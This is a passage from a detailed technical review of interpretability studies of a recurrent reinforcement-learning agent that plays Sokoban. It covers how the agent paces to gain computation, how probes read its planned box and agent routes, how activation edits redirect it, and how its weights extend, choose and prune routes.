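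With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.87 per cent of levels that it had failed before, but it failed 2.23 per cent that it had solved. It solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps and fails it with 32 or more. This suggests that the network does not run a search that keeps the best complete solution it has found, because such a search would not lose levels this way. The agent also does not always coordinate the boxes. On another level, it puts a box on a target, takes it off, puts a second box there instead, and goes on swapping the two indefinitely while another target stays empty. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say that such cases are rare.

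### Pacing

The agent sometimes takes extra time on its own. In one level, it walks back and forth several times before it touches a box, then solves the puzzle. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this pacing. If the agent gets six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

A search of the medium levels found 13,702 cycles, in which the agent's moves bring the game back to an earlier state. Most began within the first five steps of a level. When the agent started with six thinking steps, about 75 per cent of the early cycles disappeared.

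Walking in a circle changes the network's memory but gives the agent no new information, because it can see the whole board from the start. To test whether the walking itself mattered, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced each cycle of N moves with N thinking steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then passed through the same states as before for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution on the training levels. In 82 per cent of cases, no new cycle began during the N steps after the replacement. This suggests that most cycles mattered because of the time they gave the network, rather than the walking.

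Probes suggest that the network uses this time to improve its plan. The F1 score of the plan that a probe reads from the memory rises by 0.96 points per step during cycles, 60 per cent faster than the 0.60 points at similar moments in levels without a cycle. (An appendix to the same work gives 1.40 and 0.84, or 67 per cent faster.) However, the two groups of levels may differ in difficulty. If the agent tends to pace on levels where its first plan is poor, that plan has more room to improve, and it might have improved just as quickly if the agent had walked straight to a box.

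Training can reward an agent for walking in circles, despite the penalty for each step, if doing so makes the agent sufficiently more likely to solve the level. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps, so the bonus of 10 is discounted to 4.01 at the start. A two-move cycle adds 0.2 in penalties and delays the bonus, reducing its discounted value to 3.77. If the agent would otherwise solve the level half the time, the cycle increases the expected return if it raises that chance above about 58 per cent. If the agent would already solve it nine times out of ten, the cycle lowers the expected return even if it guarantees success. These calculations leave out the smaller rewards for individual boxes and depend on the step penalty. With the penalty of 0.01 that Guez and colleagues report, 54 per cent would be enough in the first case.

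Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study this incentive in general. They consider "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but earn no reward and leave the environment unchanged. An optimal policy never takes one, because it could skip straight to its next action and collect its reward sooner. While a policy is still improving, though, a thought action can increase the agent's reward if it leads to an internal state from which the agent acts better.

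In one example, an agent stands in a row of ten positions with a goal at one end. It has two internal states, and it walks away from the goal in the first and towards it in the second. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch to the second state before it moves. After four rounds it switches only when far from the goal, and after ten it walks directly to the goal in either state.

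Pacing is close to a thought action, although it briefly changes the agent's position. Hanna and Corrado also assume that rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent might "think" just to put off a penalty. In Sokoban, pacing incurs the penalty, so the agent can't use it to put the penalty off. Hanna and Corrado's optimal policy can choose the right action immediately in any state, but a DRC has only nine layers per step. If some first moves take more computation than that, pacing could remain worthwhile however long training lasts.

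Some cycles have other causes. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, and the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Either two conflicting rules or two equally strong plans could produce this hesitation. Thinking steps might resolve the conflict in both cases, so if they remove a cycle, that does not show that the agent was gaining time to plan.

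Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network paces "deliberately", which goes further than their evidence. They trained a probe to tell whether the agent was in a cycle, and it reached an F1 score of only 31 out of 100, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. The network may simply follow a heuristic of walking around first on boards with certain features. Reward would reinforce that heuristic whenever the agent did better afterwards, whatever the network was computing while it walked.

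### When the gain appears in training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tested the network at many points in its training, with eight thinking steps and with none. The gain from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium levels.

They offer two reasons for the decline. First, as the network's heuristics improve, fewer medium levels require extra computation. Second, the agent gets better at pacing when it needs time, so the steps researchers add at the start are less useful. Both reasons fit the calculation above, in which a cycle is worthwhile on uncertain levels but not on easy ones.

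The gain from thinking steps on medium levels may have shrunk partly because the agent had fewer failures left to fix. Without thinking steps, it failed 52 per cent of medium levels after 100 million training steps, but only 23 per cent by the end of training. On hard levels, it still failed 57 per cent at the end, so the gain had room to grow. The smaller gain on medium levels therefore does not show that the network had come to rely less on computation over several steps.

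The early rise is more informative, because Bush and colleagues could compare it with what was happening inside their own network. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how many more medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps, and how accurately probes could read its future moves. The two measures rose together, as expected if the agent uses the extra time to plan. But an agent also plays more consistently as it improves, which makes its moves easier to predict whether or not it plans them. Only interventions on the network can distinguish between these explanations.

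## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plans

Before researchers can edit a plan inside the network, they have to know where it is and what form it takes. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on its immediate neighbours and the DRC's memory has a position for every square. They trained probes to test this guess, then watched the plan develop before the agent moved, and finally edited it to see whether the agent's play changed to match.

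### Two labels for every square

The probes predict two labels for each square. The *agent approach direction* is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. The *box push direction* is the direction the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means the event won't happen in the rest of the level.

Suppose a corridor has five squares, A to E, with the agent on A, a box on C and a target on E. The agent moves right three times, onto B, C and D, and its last two moves push the box onto the target. At the start, the labels are:

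| Square | A (agent) | B | C (box) | D | E (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | never | right | right | right | never |
| Box push direction | never | never | right | right | never |

Once the agent stands on B, B's approach direction changes to "never". In a larger level where the agent later walks back through B to fetch another box, the approach direction would change to "left" instead. The labels describe what this agent goes on to do, which may differ from what a good player would do.

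Both labels give a place and a direction but no time. Bush and colleagues also looked for a timed list of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained a linear probe on the entire memory of one layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. This probe has 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a probe that reads one square, but it did not do much better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. They conclude that the network does not plan with a timed list, although a linear probe cannot rule out a list stored in nonlinear form.

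If they are right, the plan is a map of arrows. The arrows along one route show the order of its moves, but the map doesn't show which route to take first where routes cross, or which box to push first when two remain. This omission matters because some levels can be finished only if the boxes are pushed in the right order.

### What the probes recover

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on about 107,000 steps from 3,000 of the agent's games and tested them on 1,000 further games, played on ordinary levels outside the training set. They trained a separate probe for each layer, on the memory after the last tick of each step. One type of probe reads a single square (160 weights) and the other reads a three-by-three patch around it (1,440 weights).

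Most squares are never involved in a push, so a probe that always answers "never" can look accurate. If the agent will push boxes off five of the 64 squares, this probe is right for about 92 per cent of them. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers. The table shows these averages, calculated from their class-by-class scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

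| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Same probe on the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 80.2 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 22.6 |
| Agent approach, three by three | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 46.2 |
| Box push, one square | 86.8 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 25.4 |
| Box push, three by three | 93.7 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 52.3 |

Probes on the agent's memory score much higher than probes on the raw board, but the one-square probe of the raw board is a weak baseline. Its only input is what that square holds, such as a wall, a box or a target. This doesn't include where the nearest target is, and the probe scores zero on three of the four directions. A probe on any network that combines information from across the board would probably do better, whether or not the network forms a plan.

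Letting a probe see the neighbouring squares adds more than 20 points to its score when it reads the raw board, but only 1 to 8 when it reads the network's memory, so most of what the network has worked out about a square is stored at that square. The network also seems to store directions, not just which squares it will use. When Bush and colleagues had the probes predict whether a square would be used again, without the direction, the scores rose only slightly.

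Reading every square at once produces a map of the whole board. The arrows on these maps tend to form connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets, and sometimes the map shows a solution to the entire level within the first few steps. This continuity must come from the network, because a one-square probe reads each square separately and cannot make neighbouring arrows line up.

The maps also contain mistakes, more often in the agent's own path than in the box routes, and mostly where the agent walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first works out the box routes and then fills in the walking.

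### Fifteen ticks before the first move

To see how the maps develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. This gave the network fifteen ticks, and they read the maps after each one. The macro F1 score rose over the fifteen ticks in all three layers.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar improvement in their own DRC(3,3). They also measured the plan's length by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes, and the total grew during the thinking steps. For at least 90 per cent of the agent's box moves, their probe already gave the right direction 50 steps earlier. This figure covers only moves the agent made, so it does not penalise arrows that the agent never followed.

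A rising F1 score means the map increasingly matches what the agent eventually does. Bush and colleagues treat this as an improvement in the plan, but an agent that settled on a bad plan and carried it out would also score well. The network also starts each level with no information about that level in memory, so the first few readings would improve even if the network never planned.

Bush and colleagues got stronger evidence by building versions of the corridor trap with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. (Their text gives the second length as 4 in one place.) To solve at least half the levels of each length, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively. Each extra thinking step therefore let the agent handle about four more squares of corridor.

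The nine layers in a thinking step could pass a signal across nine squares, which is more than the width of the board. A corridor of 14 squares also has to bend to fit on the board, so its ends can be much closer together than its length suggests. If the network only needed to send information about a distant box to the corridor's entrance, three thinking steps would be more than enough. The results suggest a slower computation that follows the corridor.

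The maps from the longest corridors fit this description. At first, the agent's planned path runs straight into the nearby box. Over the following steps, a second path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When this path reaches the corridor's mouth, the first part of the plan changes, and the agent pushes the nearby box out of the way. A network that computed which squares the agent can reach might need just as long, but there is no obvious reason why it would produce arrows that trace the route the agent later takes.

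### Does it look like search?

Bush and colleagues say the process resembles parallel bidirectional search because routes grow from both boxes and targets, and several grow during the same tick. A conventional search program usually extends one route at a time.

They also saw routes change. In one level, the map shows two boxes going to the leftmost target for the first three ticks. One of them can't reach any other target, and over the next two ticks the other box's route changes to a target at the top of the board. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* describes another case, in which the shortest route takes a box along a corridor and then up onto a target. To make the final push, the agent would have to get below the box, but the box blocks the way. The network drops this route and finds a longer one.

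This evidence is qualitative. Bush and colleagues present five examples of each pattern, from levels they built to make the plans easy to see. They do not count how often routes on ordinary levels grow from boxes, from targets or from neither. Such a count would be a natural next test, since it only requires comparing the maps from consecutive ticks.

The parallel growth is also less surprising than it may sound, because a convolutional layer updates every square at once, whatever it computes. The revised routes are more interesting, but a local rule that weakens one of two routes to the same target could produce the same maps as a procedure that compares complete plans. The maps support the claim that the agent builds routes piece by piece and repairs them. Bush and colleagues make a stronger claim in their conference slides, where they state without qualification that the agent performs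 "a search-based planning procedure".

### The link across training

Early in training, the accuracy of the probes at all three layers rose together with the benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each of the 50 saved copies of the network because the labels depend on how each copy plays.

They also measured how much the map improved between the first and fifteenth ticks. Copies whose maps improved more tended to gain more from the extra time. This measure matches the hypothesis more closely than overall probe accuracy does, because it compares how much the network improves its map during the extra time with how much the agent gains from that time.

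Both results are still correlations, and they are weak evidence here. The 50 copies come from one training run, so they are not independent, and almost any two abilities that improve early in training will rise together. The measure of benefit also counts the levels a copy solves only with thinking steps but doesn't subtract those it solves only without them, so a copy that plays erratically could appear to benefit from thinking. An intervention avoids these problems because it changes the plan while keeping the weights, the level and the agent's general skill the same.

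### Sending the agent the long way round

For their main interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent can solve by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short one. In 200 of these levels, the agent has to walk along one of two paths to a region that contains all the boxes and targets. In another 200, three boxes sit beside targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either of two routes. They made 25 designs of each kind and produced the rest by rotating and reflecting them.

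The intervention g′ = g + w raises the probe's score for the chosen label from w · g to w · g + ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added one direction vector to either the first square of the agent's long path or the box's starting square, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

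As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, and the standard deviation for five trained probes and five random ones.

| Route and vector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent's path, random vector | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
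| Box route, trained probe | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box route, random vector | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained probes beat the random vectors in every layer, but some random vectors must also have sent the agent down the long path most of the time. Five success rates can average 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9 only if at least one of them is roughly 70 per cent or higher. Such a high rate is plausible because the levels offer only two paths, so any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short path without otherwise disrupting its play will send it down the long one.

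The "never" vector may also encode walls. The agent never steps onto a wall, so every wall square in the probe's training data is labeled "never", and the probe is likely to use whatever activations mark a wall. Adding its vector to the short path may therefore make the network represent those squares as walls. The agent would then take a detour because its representation of the board had changed. This would still suggest planning, but it would not show that the network uses a stored "never" to choose its path.

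Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with the direction vectors alone. The success rate fell for both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the box routes. The box result in the third layer is therefore stronger evidence than the highest figure in the table, 98.8 per cent. It depends less on the "never" vector, and random vectors succeeded only 4.1 per cent of the time.

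They also varied the strength of the edit by multiplying the vector by a constant. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones reduced the success rate. Editing more squares on the long route helped when the edit was weak but hurt when it was strong.

### The same idea on hard levels

Levels with two ready-made routes are convenient for an experiment but unlike most Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own DRC(3,3) on the hard Boxoban levels. They trained similar probes for the agent's and the boxes' directions, but changed the intervention. Adding a fixed vector raises the probe's score by the same amount whether it was already high or very low. They instead made the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen value α:

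h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the vector of activations and p is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction. If the score h · p is below α, the intervention raises it to α. Otherwise, the score stays the same. The researchers also set the scores of the competing directions to zero and searched for the value of α that worked best for each probe.

| Probe | F1 | Average success | Best-case success |
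|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, and editing with either has little effect. Only the box-direction edits often work, even though they compete with whatever else the network has computed about a difficult level.

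Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that many box edits failed when the new direction would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box against a wall that it later had to move away from. They therefore introduced the best-case score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing such an obvious deadlock.

The average success rate of 49.3 per cent for boxes is a better guide to how much control the edit gives than the best-case score, because the extra attempts could account for the whole increase. If each attempt had an independent 49.3 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87 per cent of the time, more than the observed 82.5 per cent. The same calculation for the agent's direction gives 19.8 per cent, close to the observed 20.7. If deadlocks explained most of the failures, the safe directions should have worked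 far more reliably than the average, and the best-case score for boxes should have been above 87 per cent.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Edits to the agent's path succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in one study and 7 per cent of the time in the other, but the network had to do different things in the two experiments.

| | Levels with two routes | Hard levels |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the network | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
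| Input to each probe | 32 numbers per square, from one layer | 192 numbers per square, from all three layers |
| Squares edited | The whole short route and one square of the long one | The current square of the box or agent |
| Size of the edit | The same vector each time | Just enough to reach a chosen score |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's behaviour changes in the intended direction |

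The F1 scores are not directly comparable either. Bush and colleagues averaged the scores of the five classes, while Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the classes, used harder levels, and left out the first five steps, when the plan is still forming. Bush and colleagues measured the accuracy of their probes on ordinary levels and used simple toy levels only for the interventions, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe the probes as tested on toy levels.

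The levels probably explain much of the difference in success. On the two-path levels, both paths lead to the same boxes, so the agent can change its path without changing its plans for the boxes. In the middle of a hard level, the next push usually determines where the agent walks. If an edit changes only the arrow for the agent's next move, the planned box routes still require the original move. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from some small test levels that the network prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance, which fits Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the network plans box routes first.

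Another possible cause is that the agent-direction probe reads features that only correlate with the agent's planned direction, since later edits to single channels changed its direction far more often than edits with the probe did. Correlated features might also explain why a probe can read the box routes, but they are a less likely explanation for the successful box edits, because changing a by-product of the plan would not redirect a box.

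### Changing a plan or forcing a move

An edit could also change the agent's behavior without changing its plan. If the activations for "right" feed directly into the choice of the next move, adding them would make the agent go right.

Some of the results are hard to explain this way. To push a box in a new direction, the agent has to stand on the side opposite that direction, which often means walking around the box first. On the two-route levels, the direction vector disappears after the first square or push, and the agent still has to complete the long route and the rest of the level. The maps that Bush and colleagues read four steps into such levels show the long route in place of the short one. But the "never" vectors stay on the short route throughout, which partly restricts the agent's movement.

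The corridor trap provides a sharper test, because Bush and colleagues compared marking the corridor mouth with marking the nearby box directly with the push it needs. If edits simply forced moves, marking the box should work better. In the second layer, however, marking the corridor mouth was highly successful, while marking the box did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, marking the box worked much better than marking the mouth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in the second layer or on the way to the third. An edit to the box in the third layer may be close to forcing a move, but the second-layer result requires the network to work out what a later step implies for the present push.

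Taufeeque and colleagues found that imposed plans often do not last. On a nearly empty level, they used box-direction edits to steer the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped editing, the agent switched to a shorter route. But on the level with two equally good paths, where the agent had originally started down one and turned back, an edit on only the first step made it follow either path to the end.

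A button press would explain the first case but not the second. Both make sense if the network keeps revising its plan from the current board, discarding an imposed route when it finds a better one and keeping it when switching would gain nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a more mundane possible explanation for the abandoned routes. They edited only the square the box or agent was on, so the surrounding squares still held information that contradicted the edit.

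## How the Sokoban network's weights build a plan

Probes and edits can locate a plan inside a network without explaining how the network computes it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced this computation through the weights of the DRC(3,3) network whose plans they had edited on hard levels. The paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains how the network starts a route for a box, extends it, abandons it at a dead end and chooses between alternatives.

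### What the 96 channels hold

The network has three layers of 32 channels each, so it holds 96 numbers for every square of the grid. Taufeeque and colleagues watched each channel while the agent played, guessed what it represented, and tested many of the guesses by editing activations. They found parts of the plan in 59 channels, which they call path channels. For example, a "box right" channel is highly active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right.

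| Group | Channels | What the channels represent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more directions together | not reported |
| Next action, on the grid | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
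| Next action, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, at every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | not reported |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | not reported |

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the edits on 10,000 moves and counted an edit as successful if it could make the agent take any alternative move. The scores can therefore be compared with the best-case scores for the earlier probes, which were 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent. Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time.

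The next-action channels score almost 100 per cent because they come just before the network's output, so editing them is close to forcing a move. The box channels are more relevant to planning, but they improve only slightly on the probe. The agent channels improve on it far more, and their score is probably too low because it includes steps where the agent was pushing a box, when these channels had little influence.

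To check the labels further, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the current contents of the squares and the future moves of the boxes and agent. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66 per cent with the real activations, compared with 21 per cent when they left out the future moves. For the unlabelled channels, the figures were 40 and 16 per cent, so some of them probably carry information about the plan too.

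### Two moves for one square

The arrow maps that probes read from the memory cannot show one box crossing a square going right and another later crossing it going down. The channels can represent both crossings because some are short-term (roughly the next 10 steps) and others are long-term (roughly steps 10 to 50).

At such a crossing, the short-term channel for "right" and the long-term channel for "down" are both active. The long-term channel tends to activate the short-term channel for "down", but the active short-term channel for "right" blocks this. Once the first box has passed, the "right" activation disappears and the long-term channel activates the short-term channel for "down".

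Each square can therefore store a move and its successor, which solves the problem of crossing routes, but these stored moves don't give the order of all moves in the level. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent push one box part of the way, work on another and return to the first to save steps, and they cannot explain how the network decides when to switch.

### Starting and extending a route

The network's first two layers are linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine them with the weights that follow into a single nine-by-nine filter for each channel. The filters for box movement respond to boxes and targets a few squares away. At the start of a level, they put right-pointing arrows on squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, with corresponding arrows for the other directions. These arrows form short pieces of possible routes, many of which lead nowhere.

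The recurrent layers then lengthen these pieces with three-by-three kernels. A kernel is a block of weights that computes a square's new activation from the old activations on that square and its eight neighbours. If the only large weight is on the left neighbour, the kernel copies every arrow one square to the right. The "box right" channels have a kernel much like this, which extends a route forward from the box. They also have its mirror image, which extends a route backward from the target. Taufeeque and colleagues call both plan extension kernels.

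Other extension kernels connect channels for different directions and so add turns. Their weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. The filters on the board image and the channels that mark targets add negative activation on walls and on squares past targets, which cancels the arrows that the kernels would otherwise copy there.

An LSTM normally carries its memory in a separate store called the cell state. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, performance fell by only 21 per cent. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels. Most of the plan therefore passes from one tick to the next in the hidden state, and the kernels can extend or change it each time.

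Taufeeque and colleagues see a clean pattern of one large weight per kernel when they average over many kernels. They also plotted the individual kernels that link "box down" channels, and acknowledge that most do not show this pattern. However, when they strengthened the recurrent weights by a fifth, routes extended further on boards larger than any in training, as their account predicts.

### Choosing between two equal routes

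In one test level, the box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are the same length. By the network's second tick, parts of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square. The network keeps extending the routes over the following ticks, and by the sixth it has settled on "down" for the box's square.

The choice comes from kernels that connect the short-term box channels. On each square, every direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. By the end of training, the average weight from a direction to itself is about 0.5, and the average weight to a competing direction is about −0.2. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5. These connections then contribute

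down: 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20

right: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.13

"Down" now leads by 54 per cent, up from 20 per cent. If nothing else affected the two channels, the activation of "right" would fall below zero after two more rounds. In the real network, the extension kernels keep adding activation to both channels, and the gates limit how large the activations can become.

If both directions had the same initial activation and the same weights, neither would win. In this network, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a plan for later can persist even if it conflicts with the current one.

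### Why the shorter route usually wins

The network has no need to measure two routes to prefer the shorter one, because the shorter one is usually complete first. Suppose a route takes L pushes, so it needs L arrows, and the network starts with one arrow at each end. If each update adds one arrow at both ends, the network has 2 + 2k arrows after k updates. The route is complete after

k = ⌈(L − 2) / 2⌉

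updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. A route of 6 pushes is complete after 2 updates, and a route of 10 after 4. During the two updates in between, the shorter route already receives activation from both ends, while the longer one still has a gap. The winner-takes-all mechanism can use this time to suppress the longer route.

This calculation ignores turns, which extend a route more weakly, and the first filters, which often draw more than one arrow. Real routes also grow more slowly than one square per layer. On a 20-by-20 level, they advanced 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps. If both ends advance at that pace, the gap closes by 3.5 to 5 squares per step. Similarly, in Bush and colleagues' network, each extra thinking step let the agent handle about four more squares of corridor.

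Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network prefers short routes or routes that connect early. They built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one won because the straight extension kernels had carried it there with more activation. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, the shorter route won. The outcome depended on the missing distance and the strength of the arrows, not on the total length.

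### Backing out of a dead end

A route can also fail, as one does on the 20-by-20 level where routes advanced 7 to 10 squares in four steps. It grows backward from the target until it reaches a junction, where it can continue straight up or turn. The straight extension is stronger, so the route goes up, turns at a wall and then runs into a second wall.

The network puts a strong negative activation on that last wall square. The extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative activation spreads back along the failed branch and weakens it square by square. If the branch grew backward from the target, the forward kernel carries the negative activation along it. Once the branch has faded, the other branch at the junction grows and joins the route coming from the box.

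To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations near the dead end positive. The failed branch then survived, and the network's planned route went straight through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for moments when an arrow lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square had a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They expected the lower figure for short-term channels because negative values there also come from the winner-takes-all competition and from heuristics that avoid deadlocks.

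This test is useful because it covers many levels that were not designed to show the mechanism. But the researchers selected moments when a neighbouring negative value was already present, so the percentages do not measure how often the network abandons a route in this way.

### From a box route to a move

Besides a route for each box, the network needs a path for the agent. The agent has to stand on the square above a box to push it down, so one of the agent's "down" channels copies a "box down" channel and shifts the copy up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the walk to the box. This fits Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the network works out the box routes first and the agent's path afterwards.

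Four next-action channels then pick out the arrow on the agent's square, and four more spread it across the grid for the small output network to read. After the agent moves, filters that detect the agent and boxes in their new positions subtract the arrow the agent just followed. The rest of the plan stays in place, so the network does not need to rebuild it at every step.

### How much depends on the path channels

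Taufeeque and colleagues also tested which channels carry information from earlier steps. They ran the network on the previous observation with a blank memory, then replaced the activations in one group of channels with those from this run. Those channels then held only what the network can compute in a single step, and nothing from earlier steps.

When they did this to the 59 path channels, the solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The path group is larger, so they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3 per cent. The accumulated plan is therefore mostly in the path channels. The other channels may still be essential to planning despite the smaller drop, because the network can recompute some of their contents, such as the target positions, in one step.

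Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights. They used an automatic test that labels a channel if its activations predict future moves in one direction well enough. Each network has 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels, including both short-term and long-term ones. All four have similar extension kernels, and most show the winner-takes-all pattern.

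The automatic labels are approximate. In the original network, the test finds 31 box channels and 7 agent channels, while labeling by hand found 20 and 10, perhaps because some combined channels also pass the test. The comparison across networks covers weights and predictions and does not repeat the ablations, but it makes it unlikely that the basic design was an accident of one training run.

In saved copies of the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern is present after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. That is early enough to contribute to the gain from thinking steps, which appeared within the first 70 million. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a sharp transition, based on the score

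(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight between directions. This score is +1 whenever the first is positive and the second negative, even if both are tiny. It can therefore jump from −1 to +1 while the weights barely change, and the jump doesn't show when the competition became strong enough to affect play.

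### What the transition model contains

The extension kernels encode some of the effects of actions. Pushing a box right moves it to the next square on the right, and the kernel for "right" copies the arrow to that square. The stopping signals encode the fact that a box cannot pass through a wall. In their conference abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues call this "part of a learned transition model". That description fits the evidence better than the subtitle of *Interpreting learned search*, where they claim a transition model and a value function without qualification.

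The network considers each box separately and has no unified representation of a future state. A complete transition model for Sokoban would take a whole board and a move and produce the next board. In the corridor trap, such a model would predict a board on which the first box blocks the entrance, and a planner could then search for routes on that board. The network's kernels instead extend the routes in parallel, so a conflict between routes can appear only where they meet. Taufeeque and colleagues do not explain in general how the network detects these conflicts.

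The known kernels also leave out a basic rule of the game, that the agent must walk around a box and push from another side before the box can turn a corner. The turn kernels connect one box direction to another, but their published description includes no check that the agent can reach the new side. Bush and colleagues saw their network drop a route because the agent couldn't reach that side, so some other mechanism probably does the checking.

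### Whether arrow strength is a value

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of the arrows to a value function. In a conventional planner, a bad outcome lowers the value of the moves that lead to it, and the planner picks the option with the highest value. In the Sokoban network, a wall weakens the arrows that lead to it, and the strongest direction suppresses the others.

In reinforcement learning, however, a value would reflect the penalty of 0.1 points per step, so if two routes lead to the same result, the shorter one has the higher value. The arrows don't reflect this penalty. In the test with 13 and 7 squares, the longer route won even though it takes six more pushes and so loses at least 0.6 more points. The strength of an arrow also depends on factors unrelated to reward, such as whether the last stretch is straight and whether the direction is "down".

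A conventional search assigns one value to each plan it compares, but in the network a plan's strength varies from square to square along its route and changes as activation spreads in both directions. Each layer also has its own version of the route. The plan's "value" is the pattern of activation that remains when these influences settle.

The network's critic output estimates the expected reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict this output from the network's memory averaged over the whole grid, and it explained 95.2 to 99.5 per cent of the variance. They suspect that the probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on, which nearly determines the value. The estimate thus reflects the length of the current plan, but it describes the situation as a whole, and the network does not seem to use it to choose between routes.

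### Does the network search?

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. Part of their evidence came from probes they trained to predict the critic's output from single squares, hoping to read off the values of different plans. The probes explained 41 to 79 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer, but the researchers found no pattern that matched competing plans.

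They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the position with the shortest estimated total path from start to solution. They estimated the remaining length by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target. The number of positions A* examined on a level was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the network needed, though the two should have risen together if the network searched in a similar way.

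Neither result is strong evidence against search. The probes looked for estimates of reward, but the later analysis suggests that the network chooses by the strength of its arrows, which leave out the penalty for each step. The comparison with A* assumes that more alternatives take more time. A network that extends four branches by ten squares in parallel needs the same number of updates as it would for one branch, whereas a program that extends them one at a time examines 40 squares instead of 10. Taufeeque and colleagues also noted that the network might search with a different heuristic.

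Their definition of search requires rival plans, an evaluation of each and a choice between them. The 2024 study found plans that changed over time, but it did not find two plans present at once. In the level with two equal routes, both routes are active by the second tick. The winner-takes-all kernels provide a way to choose between them, and both routes remain active when those kernels are removed.

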